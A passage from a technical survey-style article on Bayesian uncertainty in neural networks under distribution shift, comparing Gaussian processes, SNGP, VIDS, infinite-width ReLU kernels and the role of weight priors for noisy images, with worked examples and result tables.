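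With one training point, a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²)/1.01. If the label at the training point is 1, the predictions are:

| Distance from the training point | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Near the training point, the prediction follows the label. By distance 2, the model has almost returned to its prior, with a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, so its uncertainty has grown with distance, in line with the cautious view.

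The labels y do not appear in the formula for the variance, so they can affect it only through the choice of kernel settings, such as the length scale. Raising the length scale from 1 to 10 would reduce the variance at distance 2 from 0.98 to 0.05. The kernel, which is part of the prior, therefore determines what counts as far from the training data.

In classification, the function's value is the log-odds of a class, so a value of zero means 50% confidence. Far from the data, confidence falls mainly because the mean returns to zero, and variance alone lowers it much less. For example, log-odds of 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and averaging over a Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 1 lowers it only to about 98.9%.

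### The trouble with pixel distance

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. On a scale from 0 to 1, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the image by about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5 units, though people can still recognise it easily. With a length scale of 1, a training photograph provides practically no information about its own noisy copy, since the posterior variance there is within 10⁻¹³ of its prior value.

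A longer length scale makes the variance less sensitive to the noise. Two different photographs whose values typically differ by 0.25 are 13.9 units apart. If the length scale is 20 and one of them is the only training example, the variance is 0.39 at the other photograph and 0.43 after adding the noise. The noise increases the variance only slightly because it is almost perpendicular to the difference between the photographs, so the squared distances add.

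But pixel distance treats all changes of the same size alike. Brightening every value by 0.1 also moves the image by 5.5 units and leaves the frog clear. Changing a patch of 10 × 10 pixels by 0.32 per value moves it just as far, and could obscure the frog's head. The kernel can't distinguish these changes at any length scale, because it depends only on how far the image has moved.

### Measuring distance in learned features

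Liu and colleagues therefore measure distance between features, the numbers that a network computes from an image just before its output layer. Their method, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process that has a squared-exponential kernel, so uncertainty grows with distance from the training data in feature space. This would fail if the earlier layers gave an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as feature collapse. To prevent this, SNGP also limits the weights of the earlier layers so that distances between features roughly reflect distances between inputs.

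The limit works through the structure of residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. Spectral normalisation scales down a weight matrix whenever its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector, exceeds a chosen bound. If every correction changes by at most α times the change in its input, with α below 1, then a network with m blocks satisfies

(1 − α)ᵐ d(x, x′) ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + α)ᵐ d(x, x′)

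where h gives the features and d is the distance between inputs. The guarantee can be very loose. For ten blocks and α = 0.5, a distance of 1 between inputs may become anything from 0.001 to 58 between features.

Liu and colleagues reduce computation by approximating the Gaussian process with a fixed layer of 1,024 random cosine features, followed by trainable output weights. They apply the Laplace approximation to those weights alone. SNGP therefore needs only one pass through the network per image, whereas an ensemble needs one for each member.

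The experiments used a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, with results averaged over ten training runs. The deep ensemble had ten members.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted log loss | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 72.9% | 0.153 | 1.059 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 72.5% | 0.178 | 1.306 | 5.2 |
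| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 71.7% | 0.175 | 1.380 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 74.6% | 0.090 | 0.935 | 6.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6% | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.815 | 38.1 |

SNGP almost matched the ensemble's calibration at about a sixth of the time per image, but its accuracy and log loss were worse. Making only one of SNGP's two changes to the ordinary network made calibration worse than making neither, which supports the idea that features must preserve distance before an output layer can use it. SNGP was the best of all the methods at flagging house numbers and CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar.

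These results don't show an extreme fall in confidence on corrupted images. If all the calibration error came from overconfidence, the average confidence would be about 88% for the ordinary network and 84% for SNGP, far above the 10% that equal class probabilities would give.

It is less clear that SNGP measures the right distance for the grainy frog. Liu and colleagues say that the upper bound keeps features from being too sensitive to meaningless changes such as Gaussian noise, while the lower bound keeps them sensitive to meaningful ones. But if d is pixel distance, a network that removed the noise completely, giving the clean and grainy frogs identical features, would violate the lower bound. Spectral normalisation limits how much the network stretches Euclidean distances, but it does not identify which changes are meaningful.

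The conflict is milder in practice. Liu and colleagues describe strict preservation of distance as impossible and probably undesirable, since networks usually compress their inputs and too tight a bound limits what they can learn. They also cite Smith and others (2021), who report that residual networks approximately preserve distance for the smooth, low-frequency part of an image. Independent pixel noise has most of its energy at high frequencies, so a network could discard much of the noise and still preserve the coarse shape of the frog.

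Later methods keep the same idea but measure distance differently. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class and treats low density under all of them as epistemic uncertainty. It also relies on spectral normalisation. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) imposes upper and lower bounds on distances in a neural process. The model scored 90.6 at detecting CIFAR-100 images, against 81.0 for an ordinary network, with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. On biomedical images, *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that SNGP gives higher entropy than an ordinary network for out-of-distribution inputs. These detection results do not establish how uncertain a model should be about an image that is still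 recognisable.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods with the correct posterior, which they could compute because they paired real inputs from 13 tabular datasets with synthetic targets drawn from known priors. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to the true uncertainty. This is better evidence for distance awareness than a detection score because it tests the amount of uncertainty directly. However, these were regression problems on tabular data, where distance between inputs is easier to interpret than in photographs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that it misses the uncertainty between modes, which is the disagreement among very different solutions that fit the data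 equally well.

### A prior that depends on the test input

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) agree that uncertainty should usually rise far from the data, but they argue that distance alone misleads because some shifts do not hurt prediction. Their example is a logistic regression with one input variable. Its predictions remain good over the whole range if the training inputs cluster around the decision boundary, but deteriorate in the middle if the training inputs lie only at the extremes.

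An input near the training data can deserve more doubt than one farther away. Suppose the log-odds of label 1 are 10x − 5, which puts the boundary at x = 0.5. After training on inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, an input of 1 is 0.4 away from the nearest data, but its label has a 99.3% chance of being 1 if the fitted curve is right. After training only on inputs below 0.3 and above 0.7, an input of 0.5 is 0.2 away from the nearest data, but it lies where the boundary is hardest to locate.

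This argument assumes that the curve keeps rising beyond the data, as it does by construction in logistic regression. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel does not assume this, so it would still be uncertain at 1. Whether a shift is harmless also depends on the predictor. Grain hardly affects a person's ability to recognize the frog, but corruption lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 23 percentage points in the SNGP experiments. If a network's uncertainty should rise as its own predictions get worse, that network ought to be less confident on corrupted images.

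Slavutsky and Blei's method, Variational Inference under Distribution Shifts (VIDS), replaces the fixed prior p(w) with one that depends on the training inputs and the new input x*:

p(w|x₁,…,xₙ,x*) ∝ exp( Σ_y [ Σᵢ log p(y|xᵢ,w) + log p(y|x*,w) ] )

The outer sum is over the possible labels and becomes an integral when the output is continuous. With two classes, each input contributes a factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of label 1 under the weights w. This factor is the likelihood of observing the input twice, once with each label, and it is largest when p is 50%. The prior therefore amounts to adding a pair of contradictory labels at every input, including the new input x*. The extra pair has little effect if the real labels already determine the prediction at x*, but otherwise it pulls the prediction towards 50%.

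The formula adds a contradictory pair of artificial labels to each real training label, so a flexible model effectively has two labels in favour and one against, and would fit the training labels best with a confidence of only 67%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, Slavutsky and Blei weight the term that ties their approximation to the prior by only 0.001. The artificial labels then have almost no effect on the fit to the training data, but the result no longer approximates the posterior that the formula defines.

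Their central example is a logistic regression with two covariates:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

In training, x₂ is always 1/2, so the labels can determine β₀ + β₂/2 but not β₀ and β₂ individually. (Slavutsky and Blei write the sum as β₀ + β₂, which would be correct if x₂ were always 1.) When x₂ varies at test time, predictions depend on the individual coefficients.

To see what the new prior adds, hold x₁ fixed and let the training data establish log-odds of exactly 2 at x₂ = 1/2. Let β₂ still have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-odds at other values are then 2 + β₂(x₂ − 1/2), and the averaged probability of label 1 is as follows:

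| Value of x₂ | Ordinary posterior | With the extra pair of labels at the test input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
| 2.5 | 78% | 65% |
| 10.5 | 58% | 51% |

The ordinary posterior becomes less confident as x₂ moves away from its training value, because values of β₂ that gave the same predictions in training now give different ones. VIDS lowers confidence further without making the weights more uncertain. At x₂ = 2.5, the standard deviation of β₂ falls from 1 to about 0.65, because the extra labels make coefficients that bring the prediction closer to 50% more probable.

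Because VIDS conditions on the test input, adding a second unlabelled test input changes the prior and can change the prediction for the first. Under a Gaussian process, the prediction for one input does not depend on which other unlabelled inputs are included, which *Regression* calls the marginalisation property. The dependence in VIDS may be useful if a batch of inputs reveals that conditions have changed, but it treats unlabelled inputs as evidence about the weights, which standard Bayesian regression does not do.

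The full posterior is too hard to compute, so VIDS trains a second network to approximate it. That network takes the features of the test input and a summary of the training features, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the weights of the prediction layer. Training it requires examples of shifted data, which are usually unavailable, so Slavutsky and Blei create "synthetic environments" by drawing small random samples, with replacement, from the training set. Some samples differ from the full set by chance and so imitate a shift. The training objective also penalises variation in performance across these environments.

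They prove that, with enough samples, at least one will resemble the unknown test distribution to any chosen accuracy. The proof divides inputs into bins and requires every bin that occurs at test time to occur in training as well, though it allows a small amount of test probability to fall in bins missing from training. Resampling clean photographs can therefore change the share of dark pictures but can't produce grainy ones.

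The number of samples needed can also be enormous. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. Each synthetic test set had 20 images. The chance that one contains at least 18 corrupted images is about 1.6 in 10¹⁶, and a set with at least half its images corrupted would turn up only about once in 140,000 draws. The method used ten synthetic test sets at a time, so its improvement in these experiments did not come from one of them matching the real test set.

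Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with SNGP and two other distance-aware methods, DUE (a Gaussian process on learned features) and DUL (density uncertainty layers). They used two synthetic problems with 500 training and 500 test points:

| | VIDS | DUE | SNGP | DUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, root-mean-square error | 0.068 | 0.110 | 0.488 | 0.081 |
| Logistic regression, accuracy | 90.0% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
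| Logistic regression, calibration error | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.099 | 0.018 |

The linear problem had training inputs from 0 to 0.5 and test inputs from 0 to 1, with noise that grew with the input. That noise alone produces an error of about 0.058, so VIDS came close to the best possible result. In the logistic problem, the training data had no inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. VIDS was most uncertain in this gap, as it should have been, while DUE and DUL were too uncertain at the edges. Predicting from the true curve would give about 91% accuracy, so the methods differed more in calibration than in accuracy.

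On real data, VIDS had the highest accuracy in three tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and three on photographs of faces, and the lowest average error on three regression datasets. Accuracy and average error measure prediction, so they give little evidence about whether the uncertainty was right. The CIFAR-10 tests used defocus blur, glass blur and contrast changes, and the training set of 5,000 images included 500 corrupted ones, so these tests don't show how VIDS would handle noise absent from its training data.

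### Whether a standard posterior can respond to a far input

Slavutsky and Blei motivate their prior by observing that a new test input does not change the standard posterior, and they conclude that the input does not affect predictive uncertainty. *VIDS-Seg* (Fischer and Özkan Elsen, 2026), which extends the method to medical images, makes the stronger claim that the standard formulation cannot raise uncertainty when the input is far from the training distribution.

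In the Bayesian model average, the posterior p(w|D) is the same for every input, but it does not follow that the predictive uncertainty is too, because the predictions p(y|x*,w) being averaged depend on the input. Sampled weights can give similar predictions at one input and different predictions at another. In Bayesian linear regression, *Regression* gives the variance of the predicted function as x*ᵀA⁻¹x*, where A⁻¹ is the fixed posterior covariance of the weights. With a single weight whose posterior standard deviation is 0.1, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 at an input of 1 and 1.0 at an input of 10. Gaussian process regression is another counterexample, and so is the ordinary column of the two-covariate table.

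The weaker claim that nothing guarantees a rise in uncertainty is correct. Take a classifier whose log-odds are wx, and suppose that every posterior sample of w lies between 0.8 and 1.2. At an input of 1, the samples give probabilities between 69% and 77%. At an input of 10, they all give more than 99.9%. The averaged prediction is more confident farther from the data, even though the uncertainty in w is the same. Fischer and Özkan Elsen state this more accurately elsewhere in their paper, where they say that standard methods have no general mechanism that should produce higher uncertainty on such inputs.

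To study a shift of practical importance, they trained networks to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images of adults, then tested them on 5,796 images of children, including 304 of infants. For infants, the overlap between predicted and true outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to about 0.84–0.85 with every method, compared with more than 0.90 in the older groups. VIDS-Seg applies the adaptive prior only to the final layer and leaves the rest of the network fixed.

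To judge the uncertainty, Fischer and Özkan Elsen correlated each image's uncertainty map with its error map. For infants, the correlation was 0.52 with VIDS-Seg, 0.39 with an ensemble of ten networks and 0.11 with PHiSeg, a probabilistic segmentation model. Using adult data to rescale each method's confidence raised the correlations to 0.62, 0.54 and 0.33. VIDS-Seg also gave the best estimates of how well infants' hearts pumped, separating impaired from healthy hearts with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg.

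VIDS-Seg therefore located its likely errors better than the alternatives. But its advantage over the ensemble was slightly larger for the older children (0.50 against 0.35 before rescaling) than for the infants, so the gain does not appear to come specifically from detecting an unfamiliar group. The correlation depends on where uncertainty falls within an image, not on its overall level, and the AUROC used the estimated pumping function, not the uncertainty, so neither result shows whether VIDS-Seg becomes more uncertain on infants. The comparison also did not include a standard Bayesian neural network.

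## The view that Bayes' rule settles nothing without the prior

Some researchers hold that Bayesian inference alone does not guarantee confidence on a recognisable photograph or doubt about a strange one. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue for this with a thought experiment. Suppose a model contains only two hypotheses, the functions g and h, which give different outputs at every input, and that g generated the data. Enough data will rule out h, and no uncertainty about the function will then remain at any input, however far from the training data.

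For example, suppose h exceeds g by 1 at every input, the labels have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the odds start even. After 20 observations, the odds in favour of g are typically about 22,000 to 1. The function's posterior standard deviation is then about 0.007, both at an input of 1 and at an input of a million.

Now suppose that g and h agree wherever there are training data and differ by 1 elsewhere, like the two earlier weight settings that disagreed only about grain. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds. The standard deviation away from the data is 0.5 if the prior odds are even and about 0.1 if they are 99 to 1. Disagreement can reveal unfamiliar inputs only if the plausible hypotheses agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and whether they do depends on the prior. Many people expect neural networks to disagree away from the data because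 they can represent a vast range of functions. Henning and colleagues tested whether that flexibility is enough to produce this disagreement.

### Exact inference in infinitely wide networks

A Bayesian neural network might give poor results because its posterior is only approximated. Henning and colleagues avoided this problem by studying networks whose posterior they could compute exactly. If the weights have independent, zero-mean priors with variances inversely proportional to the layer's width, the network approaches a Gaussian process as its hidden layers widen. Radford Neal showed this in 1996 for one hidden layer, and later work extended it to deeper networks. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior then has the closed form given earlier for Gaussian processes.

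The kernel depends on the activation function, the rule that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For one hidden layer, its kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

k₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² xᵀx′/d

Here σ_w² and σ_b² are the prior variances of the weights (before scaling by width) and of the biases, d is the number of input values, and θ is the angle whose cosine is k₀(x, x′)/√(k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′)). The squared-exponential kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, while the ReLU kernel depends on their lengths and the angle between them.

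The difference is easiest to see without biases. Take one noise-free training input of length 1, and scale both kernels so that the prior variance there is 1. With a length scale of 1 for the squared-exponential kernel, the posterior variances are:

| Test input | Distance from the training input | Squared-exponential | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length, 30° away | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Same length, at a right angle | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
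| A tenth as long, at a right angle | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Ten times as long, same direction | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The farthest input has zero posterior variance under the ReLU kernel. It is ten times the training input, and multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by ten multiplies its output by ten, so the output at the training input determines the output at the farthest one. Adding biases weakens this effect, but the variance still does not track distance from the training input.

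Henning and colleagues explain the contrast by rewriting the posterior variance as

variance at x* = k(x*, x*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x*) k(x*, xᵢ)

where the coefficients βᵢ depend on the training inputs and on x*. With a squared-exponential kernel, the first term is the same everywhere, and the sum is large only where training inputs are close by. The sum therefore resembles a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely the data lie around a point, and the variance is roughly a constant minus that density. The ReLU kernel breaks both parts of the analogy, because its prior variance changes with the input and its covariance does not reliably fall with distance.

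In an example with two clusters of points in a plane, the uncertainty under the squared-exponential kernel traced the clusters. Under the ReLU kernel, it did not, although the network fitted the data well. HMC runs on finite networks tested whether the problem was limited to infinite width. At moderate widths, the uncertainty already resembled that of the infinite network.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) extended the work to classification and found the same pattern with HMC. On two concentric rings of data, ReLU networks were not uncertain enough in the centre or in the gap between the rings. Networks with cosine activations did much better in the two-cluster tests because their kernel is close to the squared-exponential one, so the fault is not common to all neural networks. The prior over the weights also matters. In a one-dimensional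 example, the same network fitted the data under two Gaussian weight priors, only one of them scaled by width, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports a similar contrast in approximate methods. With a ReLU network as the prior, a model became confident between clusters of training data, where its predictions were inaccurate. A prior built from random features, with a length scale like that of a squared-exponential kernel, kept the model uncertain there.

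These toy problems have one or two dimensions, and images are harder. D'Angelo and Henning used exact inference to separate pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. The infinite ReLU network was much more uncertain about one test digit than about a picture of clothing, and the points of lowest uncertainty on flat slices through image space barely looked like digits. Kernels of the squared-exponential type gave the best accuracy but did not excel at flagging unfamiliar images either. With a short length scale, the model was uncertain about some test digits, while with a long one it was confident about some unfamiliar images. No length scale could avoid both errors, because some unfamiliar images were closer in pixel distance to the training digits than some test digits were.

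### Generalising to a change or flagging it

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a periodic function observed over a limited range. They fitted it with a squared-exponential kernel and with a periodic one, which treats inputs a whole number of periods apart as identical. The periodic kernel halved the mean squared error on test data, from 0.029 to 0.014, and made the training data about 60 times as probable. But its uncertainty was as low far outside the observed range as inside it, so it no longer indicated where the data had been.

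They connect this to a bound on generalisation error from PAC-Bayes theory. The bound tightens when the model fits the training data well and the posterior stays close to the prior. A prior restricted to periodic functions helps with both, because the posterior has to move less to fit the data. It also removes functions whose predictions would have differed far from the training data.

Similarly, a prior that made a classifier ignore grain would leave it confident about the grainy frog, so its uncertainty could not flag the grain. This is a drawback only if someone wants grainy pictures flagged even when the classifier gets them right. The classifier could still be uncertain about a monkey, because it can ignore grain without ignoring an animal's shape. The conflict is between generalising to a particular change and flagging that same change. Izmailov and colleagues observe that deep ensembles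 can improve on the MAP solution at both tasks, which is compatible with this conflict because the two tasks usually involve different changes.

Part of the conflict comes from the definition of an unfamiliar input. D'Angelo and Henning count an input as out-of-distribution if it is improbable or impossible under the training distribution. They admit that this is awkward for images, because natural photographs occupy a thin region of the space of possible pixel values and minor noise is likely to move a photograph out of it. By their definition, a grainy photograph of a frog may be out-of-distribution just as a picture of a shoe is.

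However, models should not generalise to every change in appearance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some covariate shifts are artefacts that make the task impossible. A detector needs to catch these even though the set of possible labels has not changed.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using a classifier's uncertainty to detect inputs from outside the training distribution. They argue that uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane that has the features it uses to tell the two apart, and a genuine training image may be ambiguous. They argue that Bayesian methods and ensembles do not fix this mismatch. If they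 are right, high confidence on the grainy frog would be no defect, because the classifier's job is to name the animal. As an alternative, *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) separates "distributional" uncertainty, used for flagging, from the overall uncertainty of the prediction, so that a high value of the first need not mean a high value of the second. It reports that an ordinary Bayesian method of this type still generalised worse to shifted inputs, because its training also raised the overall uncertainty.

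### What independent Gaussian weights imply about grain

If Bayes' rule settles nothing without the prior, an exact posterior's output on a noisy image follows from the prior, the likelihood and the training data. Only someone who accepts the assumptions in the prior and likelihood has reason to trust that output. The usual prior, an independent Gaussian on each weight, implies a definite assumption about grain in the image, though hardly anyone chooses it for that reason.

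If a hidden unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the pixel values, adding a change e to the image changes that sum by wᵀe. With independent weights of variance α², this has a prior variance of α²|e|², whatever the pattern of e. As calculated earlier, moderate grain, a slight brightening of the whole picture and a patch that hides the frog's head can each move an image by 5.5 units. The prior therefore implies that, before training, all three have equally large expected effects on the unit, which few people who have looked at photographs would accept. The same calculation applies to a convolutional unit within the small patch of the image it covers.

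Training corrects the assumption only for changes that occur in the training data. Clean photographs vary in brightness and in how their contents are arranged, so they provide evidence about those two changes but much less about grain. The likelihood does not help either, because it treats the pixels as exact.

So neither of the two previous views can rest on Bayes' rule alone. The posterior will be confident about the grainy frog only if the prior favours networks that are insensitive to grain, and uncertain only if networks that are plausible under the prior react to grain in different ways. Good or bad results on noisy images therefore do not prove whether the sampler found the posterior. Henning and colleagues make a similar complaint about the common practice of testing new approximations on unfamiliar images, which gives the false impression that the true posterior would be good at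 detecting them. An approximation could score better because it departs from the posterior.

### The reply from function space

Defenders of standard priors reply that looking at weights one at a time is misleading. Wilson argues that the prior over functions is what matters, and that a vague prior over weights is often a fair description of people's beliefs, because they have no preference between particular settings of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, collect evidence that the architecture and the weight prior together give a reasonable prior over functions.

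Some of the evidence comes from untrained networks. Convolutional networks with random weights are good at removing noise from images, and passing CIFAR-10 images through one raised the accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%. Wilson and Izmailov also drew networks from the prior and compared their outputs on pairs of handwritten digits. The outputs were more strongly correlated when both images showed the same digit, so the prior already encoded a sensible measure of similarity.

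They also applied 17 kinds of corruption, at five severities, to 100 CIFAR-10 images and measured the correlation between a random network's outputs on the clean and corrupted versions. For many corruptions, including Gaussian noise, the correlation stayed close to 1 at every severity. It fell faster for fog, snow, brightness and saturation, which alter the colours or overall brightness. They concluded that the prior has useful symmetries of the kind needed for real-world corruptions. If so, the calculation for a single hidden unit makes the whole network look worse than it is.

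But a correlation near 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average correlation between different clean images in the same experiment was already about 0.9. If adding grain gives a correlation of 0.99, it typically changes the output about a third as much as switching to a different photograph.

The correlation also leaves out the scale of the outputs. Suppose an output is the sum of two independent parts: one depends on the features that vary between clean photographs and has a prior variance of 99, and the other responds only to grain and has a prior variance of 1. The correlation between the clean and grainy outputs is 0.995. Clean training data can determine the first part but carry no information about the second. If the fitted log-odds for "frog" are 5, the averaged confidence on the grainy image is about 98.9%, as calculated earlier. If both prior variances are multiplied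 by 100, the correlation is still 0.995 and clean data can still fix the first part at 5, but the confidence on the grainy image falls to about 69%. Wilson and Izmailov prove that, in a ReLU network without biases, changing the prior variance of the weights changes only the scale of the outputs, so their correlations cannot distinguish these two cases.

The correlations had suggested that noise was among the safe changes, but later results from near-exact sampling went against this. Izmailov and colleagues found that a small Bayesian convolutional network with a Gaussian prior was less accurate than its MAP solution on all four types of noise they tried at severity 4. A larger residual network had also been most vulnerable to noise and blur. The two studies did not use identical networks, but a prior can evidently be reasonable for natural images and still lead to poor predictions when noise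 is added.

On the other hand, a standard prior does not always fail under mild shift. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, sampled the posterior of an infinitely wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared it with an ordinarily trained finite network with matching settings:

| Test images | Accuracy, trained network | Accuracy, infinite network | ECE, trained network | ECE, infinite network |
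|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.6% | 60.9% | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| Fog, severity 1 | 56.1% | 59.0% | 0.271 | 0.042 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 28.7% | 28.9% | 0.420 | 0.134 |

Under light fog, the infinite network lost two percentage points of accuracy and remained well calibrated. Adlam and colleagues concluded that ordinary training, not only the prior, caused the finite network's overconfidence. Both networks were weak classifiers by the standards of the time, and the comparison covers fog but not noise. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that priors of this family are unsuitable for shifted images in general.

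Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that the prior probably gives much more weight than desired to solutions outside the datasets people usually consider. Their reply rebuts the charge that a Gaussian prior over weights is meaningless, but someone can have no preference between weight settings without having a considered opinion about grainy inputs.

### Settling on a wrong model and failing to settle

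Wilson and Izmailov also say that "every model is misspecified", and misspecification might explain the failure on noisy images. A model is usually called misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. With more data, the posterior of such a model concentrates on the least bad hypothesis, which may predict worse than the earlier average over hypotheses.

Suppose a label is "frog" half the time, but the model allows only a probability of 0.3 or 0.8. With even prior odds, the averaged prediction is 0.55, which is nearly right. After 100 labels, 50 of them "frog", the odds favour 0.3 by about 800,000 to 1, and the prediction is 0.30. The model now has hardly any epistemic uncertainty, even though its prediction is wrong. Wilson makes the same point about Bayesian averaging in general, which assumes that one hypothesis is correct and so can get worse with more data if the truth is a combination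 of several.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that their noisy images present a different problem from ordinary misspecification. The model contains a reasonable solution, they say, because the MAP solution is one of its settings and copes better with the noise. But the posterior fails to concentrate. Many settings that give similar predictions on clean photographs keep their prior weight, and their predictions differ on noisy ones. A richer set of hypotheses would be a sensible response to ordinary misspecification, but here it could make matters worse by adding more settings whose predictions differ under noise.

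One could still call the prior misspecified, in the sense that it gives too much weight to networks that nobody would consider plausible. A prior can have this problem even when one of the hypotheses is good, because the problem is how it distributes probability among them.

A posterior's failure to concentrate is not always harmful. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows that in networks with many more hidden units than they need, the posterior of each weight stays close to its prior. The simplest case is a linear network with one input and M hidden units, whose output is βx, where β is the sum of M products of two weights. When the data determine β exactly, the prediction at any input is certain, but each weight still keeps almost its full prior variance. The covariance between the two weights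 in a product is only β/M, which is 0.01 when β = 1 and there are 100 hidden units.

Kobialka and colleagues use results like this to defend the independent Gaussian prior, which respects several symmetries of such networks. Uncertainty on noisy images depends on whether the undetermined combinations of weights affect the output. They never do in the linear example, but in an image classifier some may have no effect on clean photographs and a large effect on grainy ones.

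More clean photographs would not remove that uncertainty, and D'Angelo and Henning doubt whether uncertainty should be called "epistemic" when the available kind of data cannot reduce it. Grainy photographs could reduce it, and so could a prior that favours networks insensitive to grain.

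## Why an exact posterior can fail when inputs change slightly

A Bayesian model average can be less accurate on noisy images than an ordinarily trained model. Izmailov and colleagues explain this by a difference in how the exact posterior and the MAP solution treat combinations of weights that don't affect predictions on the training data. Their argument starts with handwritten digits, where some of the unused weights are easy to find.

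### Pixels that are always black

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The digits are in the middle, so many pixels near the edge are black (zero) in every training image. These pixels are dead inputs, meaning they never vary in the training data.

In a fully connected network, each hidden unit in the first layer computes

z = φ(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + b)

where the x's are pixel values, the w's are the unit's weights, b is its bias and φ is the activation function. If a pixel is zero, its product with its weight is zero too. Changing that weight from 0.1 to −5 leaves every prediction on the training set exactly as it was.

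Lemma 1 of the paper states that the posterior of such a weight equals its prior, provided that the prior treats the weight as independent of all the others. The proof is short. Write w for the dead pixel's weight and v for all the other weights. The prior is then p(w) p(v), and the likelihood is p(D|v), because w does not affect it. Bayes' rule gives

p(w,v|D) = p(D|v) p(v) p(w) / p(D) = p(v|D) p(w)

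The factor for w is still the prior, regardless of the size of the training set, so 60 million digits with the same black border would leave w just as uncertain.

The MAP solution maximises the same product, and because each factor can be maximised separately, it sets w to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for a Gaussian centred on zero. In ordinary training, the data have no effect on w, so weight decay gradually shrinks it towards zero. Izmailov and colleagues also trained networks without weight decay, which leaves such weights at their random starting values. These networks were still competitive on corrupted digits because training usually starts from small weights. Starting from larger weights made the networks less robust to most of the corruptions, as expected if the unused weights cause the loss of robustness.

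A posterior sample does not set all the unused weights to zero, even though zero is the most probable value of each, because there are many of them. If 300 weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 0.01, their joint density is highest when all are zero, but in almost every draw their squares add up to about 3, so practically no sample comes close to the peak. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the weights of one hidden unit as a 28-by-28 picture. The MAP weights formed a clear pattern and were near zero at the edges, while the HMC sample looked like random noise.

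This makes no difference on clean test digits. But if noise brightens the border, each sampled network multiplies the new pixel values by its own random weights and passes the result to the next layer, whereas the MAP solution multiplies those values by zero.

Proposition 1 formally states that the MAP prediction does not depend on the dead pixel's value, but the averaged prediction generally does. In the proof, the pixel becomes so bright that its contribution outweighs all others, and a sampled network's predicted class then depends on its random weights instead of the digit. This part of the proof considers only extreme brightness and assumes that the other weights are bounded, which is not true under a Gaussian prior. It establishes that the sensitivity exists, but not how much harm mild noise does.

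### Any fixed linear relation among the inputs

Deleting the dead pixels would fix only one case of the problem, which arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation, even if every pixel varies.

Suppose that two pixels are always equal in training. A hidden unit's response to them can be written as

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = pu + qv

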